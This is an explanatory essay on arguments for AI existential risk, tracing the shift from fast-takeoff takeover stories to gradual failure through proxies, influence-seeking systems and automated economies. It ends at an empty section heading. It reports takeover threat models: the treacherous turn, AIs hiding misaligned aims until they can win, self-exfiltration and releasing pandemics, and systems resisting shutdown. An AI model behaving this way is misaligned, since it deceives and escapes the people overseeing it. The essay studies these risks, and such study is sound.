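# From Fast Takeoff to Gradual Failure in the Case for AI Risk

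## What the AI risk case says and how its main story changed

The AI risk case is the argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent. In its best-known early version, one AI system quickly becomes far more capable than people, escapes its makers' control and takes over the world. From the late 2010s onward, several writers added slower scenarios. In some, AI systems become very good at hitting measurable targets that are poor substitutes for what people want. In others, people gradually hand over work and decisions to AI until they can no longer control their own economies and governments.

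### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the literature takes its definition from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, including Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long report that breaks the case for AI risk into steps. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a future in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, but have permanently lost any say over what happens next. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole argument on an outcome of the second kind.

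A disaster that kills millions but leaves the survivors able to rebuild is not existential in this sense. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, calls a risk "catastrophic" if it could do serious damage worldwide and cause ten million deaths or more. But he points out that a merely catastrophic failure could throw institutions into disorder, and the next failure might do far more damage than it otherwise would.

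Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives an example. Engineers cannot directly install a wish to help people, so they train a system on outward signs of having helped, such as people expressing approval. A system with more power over its surroundings might then get the most approval by drugging people. Approval is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Proxies can cause trouble without AI too. A police force can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by making crimes harder to report.

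Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" more broadly than most, applying it to economies, cultures and states as well as to machines. They call such a system aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. The broader usage matters because, they argue, people could lose control of society even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

A route is a specific way AI could lead to existential catastrophe. In one route, an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory and releases a pandemic. In another, a government gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies and so has little reason to listen to its citizens.

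Most individual routes to catastrophe are conjunctions, "and" claims that are true only if all their parts are true. The takeover story, for example, requires that someone builds a very capable system and that the system is misaligned, gets free, and wins. Carlsmith's version has six such conditions. A list of separate routes to catastrophe is a disjunction, an "or" claim that is true if at least one of its parts is true. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that a conjunction is never more probable than any one of its parts, and a disjunction is never less probable than any one of its parts.

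The two forms can affect the overall probability very differently. If four conditions are each 80 percent likely and independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. If three routes are each 10 percent likely and independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 27 percent. If the routes are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 10 percent, if they only ever occur together, to 30 percent, if no two can occur together.

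Real arguments mix conjunctive and disjunctive forms. Every route in the AI risk case requires someone to build very capable AI, so the case looks roughly like "A and (B or C or D)", where A is that shared requirement and B, C and D are the conditions specific to each route. Evidence against A weakens every route, but evidence against B may not weaken C or D.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes it more loosely, as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. People argue about its speed because a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond. For example, a government could pass a law during a two-year takeoff but not during a two-day one.

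In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test in 2018. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, while the world economy has lately grown at about 3 percent, which takes more than twenty years to double it. AI Impacts applied a scaled-up version of the test to estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC, looking for periods in which output doubled without ever having doubled before in four times that period or less. It found one fairly clear case, between 4000 and 3000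 BC, and a probable one in the millennia before, around the start of farming, where the records are very thin.

Bostrom and Christiano define takeoff speed differently. Bostrom measures the time between a machine reaching human level and becoming radically superintelligent. Christiano looks at the economy and asks whether weaker AI has already changed the world substantially by the time the strongest AI arrives. A two-year takeoff could therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. "Gradual takeoff" is a less confusing name for what Christiano had in mind. In a fast takeoff, events move so quickly, or stay so concentrated in one project, that the rest of the world cannot respond.

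*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that output is also an imperfect measure of AI progress. Suppose AI makes up a tenth of one percent of the world economy and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows at 3 percent. After three years, AI is still only about a tenth of the economy. After four years, total output is up by about 75 percent, which is less than a doubling. In the fifth year, it more than doubles. Christiano's test would class this as a fast takeoff, although the AI sector grew at a steady rate and anyone watching that sector instead of total output would have had years of notice.

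### From one story to several

The older story goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In 1965 he observed that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than any person at such tasks could design a still better machine, which could do the same in turn. He called this process an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

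Yudkowsky (2007), a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned that an AI able to improve itself might gain intelligence extremely fast. His warning appeared in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later developed the idea at book length. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on speed, Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. A project far enough ahead might gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* notes that both men offered example scenarios in which a single AI rapidly reaches that position.

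Kaj Sotala, who wrote for the Foundational Research Institute, was among the first to systematically present other stories alongside this one. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) listed four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage, including a gradual handover of power by people who profit from it. By February 2018 he was arguing that focusing on one detailed scenario made researchers likely to miss others and gave critics an easy target. He kept the older story as his first example, calling it "the classic takeover".

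That same month, in *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for a continuous, widely spread acceleration over a breakthrough within a small group. His main reason was that before anyone builds a powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. His argument was about speed and left open what a disaster would look like if no single system leapt ahead.

He took that up a year later in *What failure looks like* (2019), where he called the sudden takeover by a malicious machine a stereotype and said things would probably not go wrong that way. He described two other routes. In one, society optimizes ever harder for proxies and slowly loses control of its direction. In the other, training produces influence-seeking systems, which tend to gain and keep power whatever their final aim, and these eventually stop cooperating. But he wrote that a fast enough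 takeoff would move his expectations back toward the stereotype, and that the same basic problems would then play out inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose influence because machines would become the more competitive choice for almost every role, including decision-making. This could happen without a jump in ability or a coordinated grab for power by AI systems. They called the process gradual disempowerment, which has since become the usual label for step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

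Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, again made the case for a sudden takeover in September 2025, when they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the retreat from that story was not steady. If anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, they write, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes its central scenario, in which an AI steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, and only afterwards improves itself into a true superintelligence. In the classic version, self-improvement comes first and supplies the power to take over, but the outcome is the same.

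The case for AI risk thus broadened to include gradual accounts while keeping the older ones. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of the gradual accounts, calls them a new class of scenarios alongside the conventional ones, and his examples of the conventional kind run from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter to works of 2025 and 2026. ("New" slightly overstates it, given Sotala's 2016 list and Christiano's own statement in 2019 that none of his concerns were novel.) *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as one pathway among several. Researchers also still study Good's feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) works through the mathematics of AI that speeds up AI research, and finds the most explosive kind of growth harder to reach than recent economic models had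 suggested.

Defenders of the AI risk case can now answer doubts about a sudden takeover by pointing to other routes to catastrophe, a reply that was much less available in 2014. The reply has force if each of those routes has its own support. It has much less if defenders simply add a new route whenever an old one runs into trouble, which may only make the case harder to refute.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20 percent, mostly from a sudden takeover, and then becomes convinced that a sudden takeover cannot happen. Should they subtract all of the probability they had assigned to a sudden takeover, part of it, or hardly any?

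## The view that a sudden takeover is still the main danger

Yudkowsky, Soares and a number of other researchers still think a sudden takeover is the main danger. They expect AI to become far more capable than people, probably soon after it can do original science, and people to lose the contest for control that follows. If they are right, most of the risk from AI still comes from a takeover. Bad proxies and a gradual loss of human influence might cause problems in the years before it, but they would not determine the outcome.

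### The argument step by step

The argument starts with AI automating AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes companies already using AI to write code, analyze papers and generate training data. If AI could handle the whole process, from choosing a question to training the next model, a company could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

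According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which AI does much of the work of improving AI. He expected progress to accelerate from there. Each improvement then speeds up the next, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

Next, one project pulls far ahead. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and the leader's research becomes ten times faster once AI does all of it. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made thirty months of progress at the old rate. A lead of that size might give the leader, or its AI, a decisive strategic advantage.

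Self-improvement is not the only reason people give for expecting a large gap. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, published in April 2023 by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, points out that evolution never selected human brains for science, that people can hold very little in working memory, and that software gains from extra hardware in a way that brains cannot. Any one of these advantages might carry AI past people, and AI would stay near human level for years only if none of them did. The essay's example is the board game Go, where programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within a year. Go is a favorable case, though, because a program can play millions of games against itself, while many scientific ideas need slow experiments to test them.

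The fourth step is concealment. An AI whose aims differ from its makers' has a reason to behave well for as long as they could retrain it or switch it off. Once it can defeat them, the same aims give it a reason to stop behaving well. Bostrom called this change the "treacherous turn". If he was right, good behavior in testing is weak evidence of good aims, since both a friendly system and a patient hostile one would show it. The change could also be abrupt, because a small difference in ability could determine whether the AI acts. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that expects to hide 95 percent of what it is doing waits, while one that is sure of hiding everything acts.

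Finally, engineers can usually learn from a failure and try again, but a takeover would leave nobody to do so. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing a colleague, Bob, before making him dictator of a country. A trial run as dictator of a small town would prove little, because the townspeople could still overpower him and he would know it. Likewise, they argue, nobody can safely test how an AI behaves when it really could take over.

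Only some of these steps depend on speed. The second and third do, the third because a lead of a few months matters little if rivals can catch up. Concealment and the lack of a second try require only that AI eventually becomes far more capable than people. They could apply after thirty years of steady progress, and to many AI systems acting together as well as to one. A takeover would therefore still be possible if takeoff were slow, even though no single project would become all-powerful.

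### AI 2027 and other versions of the story

The best-known recent version is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming early in 2027, then the rest of its research, and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. One of its models develops aims of its own and begins designing a successor that will serve those aims. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company presses on because a Chinese rival is close behind, and the AIs cooperate with people until 2030, when the AIs no longer need people and kill them with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and replaces the model with ones it can monitor better, and people survive.

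In this scenario, the jump in ability takes less than a year, but the AIs then wait several years before turning on people. So a fast takeoff may settle the outcome years before any catastrophe, while life still looks normal or even very good.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objects that both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book rest on an old argument from Good and Bostrom, and that nobody has observed its first step, sustained self-improvement. He also argues that research is yielding less. Between 2021 and 2025, yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 while spending rose several times over. But scores on that test cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains had to shrink as models approached the top. And in the argument he disputes, the runaway loop begins when AI can do the whole research job, so its absence before then is to be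 expected.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on one scenario. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they made their fictional AI, Sable, especially slow so that readers could follow events. They find it just as plausible that Sable's makers would simply tell it to improve itself and that it would succeed.

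*Foom & Doom 1* describes a more extreme possibility, in which the danger comes from a new kind of AI rather than today's language models. Going from a seemingly irrelevant prototype to superintelligence might then take between zero and 30 person-years of research and very little computing power. At the upper end, a team of thirty could do it in a year. The essay calls this belief unusual. Because the jump would happen outside language models, their steady progress is little evidence for or against it.

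### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

A feedback loop makes growth accelerate only under some conditions, which Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* tries to explain. Better AI does more AI research, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work.

Whether software progress accelerates depends on a number usually written *r*, which is how many times software capability doubles when total research input doubles. "Capability" here means how much research the AIs can do on a fixed stock of chips. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. At exactly 1, capability keeps doubling at a constant rate.

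Suppose a company has just automated its research, and at its current pace it needs twelve months to do as much research as it has done in its whole history. If *r* = 2, capability doubles twice by the end of the year, so the AIs work four times as fast. The next doubling of total research requires twice as much work, but at four times the pace it takes only six months. The one after that takes three months, then one and a half. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, any number of them would fit into two years. In practice the process would stop when the software neared the limit of what the chips can do.

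If *r* = 0.5, capability rises by half a doubling, or about 41 percent, in the first year. The next doubling of research again requires twice as much work, but the AIs are only 1.41 times as fast, so it takes about 17 months. The two after that take 24 and 34 months. AI keeps improving without any human researchers, but more and more slowly.

Each doubling of research takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. With *r* = 1.2, that factor is about 0.87. Ten doublings would make the software about 4,000 times as capable. If the first took a year, all ten would take almost six years, but if automation had made research eight times faster at the outset, they would take less than nine months. So an *r* above 1 is not enough to produce a sudden takeoff, which also depends heavily on the starting pace.

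### Current estimates

Eth and Davidson estimated the return, *r*, by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. They found that software had probably improved faster, which puts *r* above 1. They concluded that, with enough automation, AI systems could produce dramatically better successors within months, even without more chips.

Later in 2025, Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, used a central value for *r* of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both *r* = 0.5 and *r* = 2, so the estimate favors acceleration but does not establish it. The paper gives about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than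 ten. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, including gains from both chips and software.

How far the process could go depends on how much software can still improve. Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency could rise by another 6 to 16 factors of ten. In Davidson's illustration, a company goes from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts to 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. He adds that the model is extremely basic and that he and Houlden put little faith in its specific numbers. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper objected that half the inputs to one key estimate were guesses from five laboratory employees. The model shows which quantities matter, but nobody has measured them well, so the odds are best read as careful opinion.

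Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that progress is measured frequently in only a few areas of software, such as computer chess. Estimates of the returns for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning (training by reward) put considerable weight on values above 1 but are too uncertain to rule out values below it.

Computing power may matter more than *r* suggests, because researchers need it to test ideas. A huge automated workforce can speed research up a great deal if extra thinking can replace experiments, but if every idea needs a large experiment, most of that workforce will be waiting for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that an explosion requires labor to be able to substitute for computing power and AI to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. In one of the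 paper's analyses, labor and computing power substitute for each other easily, but in another, which allows for the growing size of leading experiments, they hardly do so at all.

Eth and Davidson accept that the need for computing power and long training runs would slow progress, but they expect better algorithms to make both experiments and training more efficient. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* identifies one quantity as probably the most important unknown when the stock of chips is fixed. This is also where the intuitions of Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two prominent skeptics of a sudden takeoff, differ most from those of the AI Futures Project. Nobody can measure the quantity yet and it has no historical analogue, so both sides are guessing.

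Estimates of how long takeoff would last also depend on the starting point. In work for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2023, Davidson gave takeoff a 25 percent chance of lasting less than a year and a 50 percent chance of lasting less than three. He counted from AI that could readily do a fifth of all cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and assumed that AI would reach that second point by 2100. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within another year. *AI 2027* describes a similar pace. In an early 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that AI's progress in programming over the previous three to five months had been faster than the group expected. That suggests that takeoff may start sooner, but it is little evidence of how long takeoff would last.

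### Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano

If Christiano is right that weaker AI will transform the world first, economic growth should give plenty of warning. Yudkowsky disputed this in a September 2021 online chat with him about takeoff, which *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* summarizes. He expected the world economy to keep growing at an ordinary rate, about 5 percent a year, until AI suddenly killed everyone, so people would never see output take off.

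He argued partly that institutions limit how much AI can change. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he noted, and the rest of the time goes to approval and production, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. Laws and habits would likewise keep useful AI out of house-building and much other work. An AI that could act without permission would face none of these delays, so its effect on the world could be far larger than that of a slightly weaker predecessor.

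He also argued that gradual technical progress can have sudden effects. In a nuclear chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, then after 10,000 generations fewer than one in ten thousand of the original number remain. If they produce 1,001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Self-improving AI might have a similar threshold, which the model with *r* describes.

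Yudkowsky's main historical example compared chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are similar even though only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for this kind of usefulness, whereas AI developers work for it at every stage and will therefore find partial versions of it early. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows that small changes in a mind's design can make a very wide range of abilities possible.

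Christiano's point weakens the analogy considerably, because companies do sell whatever partial abilities they have. But it does not rule out a threshold, and he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* proposes distinguishing "fast" from "discontinuous" progress, which resolves part of the disagreement. Progress could follow a smooth curve and still be too fast for governments to respond. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* adds that a smoothly improving system may cross a dangerous threshold between one version and the next, for instance in persuasion or biological research.

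### Would slow growth save us?

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that even a slow takeoff would very likely end in catastrophe. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, another page of their supplement, they write that their predictions are "about endpoints, not pathways". AI might become dangerous in six months, or the field might stall for six years until someone has an insight that takes six more to mature. In either case, they argue, AI keeps improving and people cannot keep up. In their view, the point of no return comes when any group of AIs could take the planet's resources for itself.

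They illustrate this with someone who raises unfriendly dragons, hoping to enslave them. How quickly the dragons grow up hardly matters, because once they are mature, they will need only a brief signal to act together and burn their owner.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the comparison with dragons in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. All three work at Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. They argue that nobody knows whether slow growth would help in taming dragons, because dragons do not exist. They see a long middle range between a powerless system and an unbeatable one, and they place Microsoft in it today because nobody could easily switch the company off, but it could not conquer the world. They expect that AIs in that range would sometimes resist control and fail, and that people could study the failures and correct them. They add that OpenAI's models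 became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, watched for problems and fixed what it found. They also argue, as the title suggests, that the theory makes no testable predictions.

That record is good evidence that developers can correct faults they can see. It is weaker evidence about a system that knows it could win, because none of those models was in that position. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a better answer. It argues that there would be many generations of Bob, each with more real power than the last. For the danger to stay hidden, a misaligned generation would have to conceal its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, and care enough about its successors' victory to wait for them. The piece predicts that people would see many failures of growing size before any fatal one.

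Another participant replied that giving itself away early is an obviously bad strategy for an AI, and that the AIs worth worrying about will not do it. Others feared that companies would fix each visible symptom and carry on, leaving the less visible problems unfixed.

The disagreement is about whether AIs will show bad aims before they become good at hiding them. If they do, a slower takeoff helps, because people can learn from more generations of AIs that still hide their aims badly. The dragon comparison assumes that they do not, or that the owner learns nothing from a young dragon's bites. It shows that slow growth alone would not make AI safe, but not that extra time is worthless. Someone who stops believing in a fast takeoff should therefore lower their probability of an AI takeover, but has no reason to lower it to zero.

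## The view that control is lost through proxies and influence-seeking systems

Anyone who no longer expects a fast takeoff but still expects a catastrophe needs to explain how a slower takeoff would go wrong. Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* gives the best-known explanation. It assumes that businesses and governments already use AI almost everywhere. Part I is about bad proxies, and Part II is about influence-seeking systems.

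Both parts describe what happens if people fail at "intent alignment", which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. In the comments on the post, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Part I: getting what can be measured

Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. In Christiano's example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help worked. Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies to find those that improve whatever people can measure.

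An invented example shows how a proxy can improve while the real goal does not. A city has 1,000 crimes a year, victims report all of them, and the mayor judges the police by the number of recorded crimes. The force has 1,000 units of effort. Preventing a crime takes 10 units, and discouraging a victim from reporting one takes 2. If the force puts all its effort into prevention, it stops 100 crimes, leaving 900 real crimes and 900 recorded ones. If it puts it all into discouraging reports, 500 reports disappear, leaving 1,000 real crimes and 500 recorded ones.

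Discouragement is far better by the mayor's measure. Each unit of effort moved from prevention to discouragement lowers the recorded total by 0.4 and raises the real one by 0.1. A force that tries many policies and keeps whichever ones lower the recorded total will end up shifting effort to discouragement, even if nobody plans it.

Suppose the mayor finds out and adds an anonymous survey of victims. Hiding a crime from both the records and the survey now costs 12 units, so the force could hide only 83 crimes. Prevention, which removes 100, is the better policy again. Then an AI system finds a way to hide crimes from both for 4 units each. The force can now hide 250, so hiding crimes again lowers the figures more than preventing them does. AI might also make prevention cheaper, and the problem would go away if preventing a crime cost less than 4 units. Christiano's argument therefore depends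 on faking a result becoming cheaper than achieving it, and staying cheaper even as people fix their measures.

He expects the repairs to succeed for a while. But as AI makes the economy more complicated, people can no longer work out good repairs by reasoning, so they have to find those by trial and error too, judging each one by some measurable result. The mayor might keep whichever system of police oversight makes residents feel safest, but the police can make them feel safer with reassuring news as well as by reducing crime.

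Christiano applies the same reasoning to the rest of society. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Some countries try to slow down but fall behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a time, so educated opinion is divided about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a consensus that something is. He calls this "going out with a whimper".

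One reader asked why AI should make this worse, given that human organizations have always chased easy measurements. The reader added that a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that nothing about AI in general rules that out. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with machine learning, which mostly consists of trying things and doing more of what works. The argument in Part I therefore depends on that description being accurate. If AI helps people think about hard questions as much as it helps them hit measurable targets, the gap between proxy and goal might not grow.

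Part I may also happen faster than it sounds. In the same discussion, Christiano said that he expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before a period of explosive change, so the loss of control he described might look brief to an onlooker. He later added that he counts the catastrophic versions of Part I as a form of misaligned power-seeking, and that power-seeking is the main way the problem would become permanent. On this account, people lose control because of bad proxies and cannot regain it because of influence-seeking systems, so it would be a mistake to give Part I and Part II separate probabilities and add them up.

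### Part II: influence-seeking systems and a sudden end

Training an AI system means trying a vast number of small changes and keeping those that improve its score. A system that wants to do what people ask will score well. So will a system that wants power and understands that a good score is the way to get it, because people give more work and more access to systems that perform well.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason to worry is that many different goals make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target. One reason for hope is that training changes systems gradually, so it may produce one that is roughly trying to do the right thing before any is capable enough to benefit from scheming. But if that system still slightly misunderstands its task, a small push toward seeking influence might raise its score as much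 as a better understanding would. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

Influence-seeking systems would be hard to detect and remove. If a company gives more responsibility to systems that seem cooperative, seeming cooperative becomes the best way to gain responsibility. To catch systems that are pretending, inspectors must understand more than the systems do. Once AI is too sophisticated for humans to inspect, other AI systems will have to do it, and the same training might make them seek influence too.

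At first, the systems look harmless and make themselves useful by earning money for their owners and giving reasonable advice. Now and then one fails badly. An automated company runs off with the money, or an automated police system starts seizing resources when officials try to shut it down. Christiano warns that if people deal with every small failure promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify an expensive response.

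Christiano expects the final loss of control to come when society relies on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to cooperate, because they may gain more from a collapse than from the existing order. He expects the trigger to be a shock such as a war or a serious cyberattack. A few systems stop behaving as intended, which makes the shock worse and exposes other systems to conditions unlike those in their training. Frightened people and failing institutions add to the damage. Afterward, powerful influence-seeking systems remain, and people probably cannot get rid of them.

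Failures are far more dangerous when they happen together. Suppose a country depends on 100 automated systems, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, and can cope with up to 20 failures at once. If the systems fail independently, the chance of more than 20 failures in a year is less than one in a billion billion. If they share a flaw that makes them all fail at once, the chance is 1 percent a year, or about 26 percent over thirty years. An inspector who examined each system separately would find the same 1 percent in both cases. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that shared flaws are hard to notice from outside. When many similar AI agents check a piece of work and all make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation to a supervisor.

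In Part II of the post, influence-seeking systems gain power gradually, but the story ends suddenly. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", and it leaves no chance to correct course afterwards. It is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that many systems throughout society turn instead of one system in a laboratory. Evidence that AIs cannot keep bad aims hidden would therefore weaken Part II as well as the classic takeover story. Christiano also allows for a quiet version, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

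Another reader objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, and so would have reason to police one another. The reader noted that the world might never recover if every national leader launched a coup at the same time, but that this does not make it likely. Someone replied that a similar thing had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without any strong agreement to act together. The objector still thought that systems about as powerful as today's companies would have difficulty causing a collapse against opposition, but that systems as powerful as countries could do it fairly easily. That seems right, and it means that the risk in Part II depends heavily on how much power people hand over to these systems before they find out what the systems are like.

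A third reader later went back to the post for examples and came away less convinced, because the passage on the final collapse does not explain what the failing systems would actually do, or whether they would need control of armies or basic infrastructure for the damage to be permanent. This is a fair complaint. Christiano's general claim is that things will probably end badly if training keeps producing influence-seekers and people cannot select against them. That claim does not depend on these details, but without them it is hard to estimate how likely the collapse is.

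### Why Christiano told a "business as usual" story

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for an early proposal for digital money, replied to *What failure looks like* that no single story could clearly cover most of the risk, even one as broad as this. He listed five more possibilities. AI-powered propaganda might leave everyone effectively insane. Groups of people might settle space with the help of their AIs and build utopias that are in fact terrible. One AI might come to control a whole economy and then take over. AIs might lock in a mistaken version of human values. Finally, he thought a sudden takeover was still quite plausible, for instance if a lot of spare computing power was available when somebody found the last missing idea.

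Christiano answered that the AI-controlled economy and the sudden takeover would aggravate the dangers he had described without changing their broad outline. He considered the other three separate problems, which people could face even if AI systems tried to do what their operators wanted. He thought it particularly important to understand failure under "business as usual", so that people could separate objections to the idea that any risk exists from objections to aggravating factors such as fast takeoff, war and people being "asleep at the wheel".

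A reader who is sure that a fast takeoff cannot happen can dismiss any argument for AI risk that begins with one. Ruling out a fast takeoff also makes the situation in Christiano's version less dangerous, but the reader still has to explain why proxies would not diverge from real goals, or why training would not produce influence-seeking systems. The story adds no evidence that either would happen, but it shows that neither requires a fast takeoff.

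Dai questioned how Christiano had sorted the five possibilities, and he worried that readers would remember one vivid story as the main or only thing to fear from AI.

### Critch's automated companies

Dai's AI-controlled economy resembles the one described in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), although in Critch's version no single AI is ever in charge. Competing technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Businesses that adopt it make faster and more creative deals, and the rest fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities soon form a self-sufficient trading network, which Critch calls the "production web". Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all of its human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

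Life improves at first, and goods become so cheap that nobody can show in court that the companies harm consumers. Worried board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, until humanity dies out.

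Critch retells the story with the parts rearranged, but every variant ends the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and boom, so the stricter countries either relax their own rules or lose importance.

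Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to continue despite disruption and does not depend on who carries out which step. He compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going.

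Competition can do this without anyone choosing the outcome. Suppose fully automated companies make up 1 percent of an economy and grow by 30 percent a year, while human-managed companies grow by 3 percent. After twenty years, the automated companies make up about half of the economy, and after thirty they make up over 90 percent. This can happen even if no human-managed company switches to full automation or goes bankrupt.

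Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough. He thinks it would be valuable, and arguably necessary, both to try to give every AI system a strong preference against harming humanity and to reduce the pressure to compete. He thinks processes like this could arise in fast takeoffs as well as slow ones, so an argument about speed would not settle whether he is right.

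One commenter asked where a company that truly served its owners would go wrong. It could automate completely, join the same network and produce just as efficiently, and then use its resources as its shareholders wished. This is a strong objection, because in Critch's story training has shaped the companies' real aims around business success, and nobody can read those aims. Misalignment is therefore doing much of the work, and competition explains why the misaligned companies spread and why nobody can stop them. (Kulveit and colleagues later argued that people could lose their influence even without misalignment.)

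### Evidence from 2026

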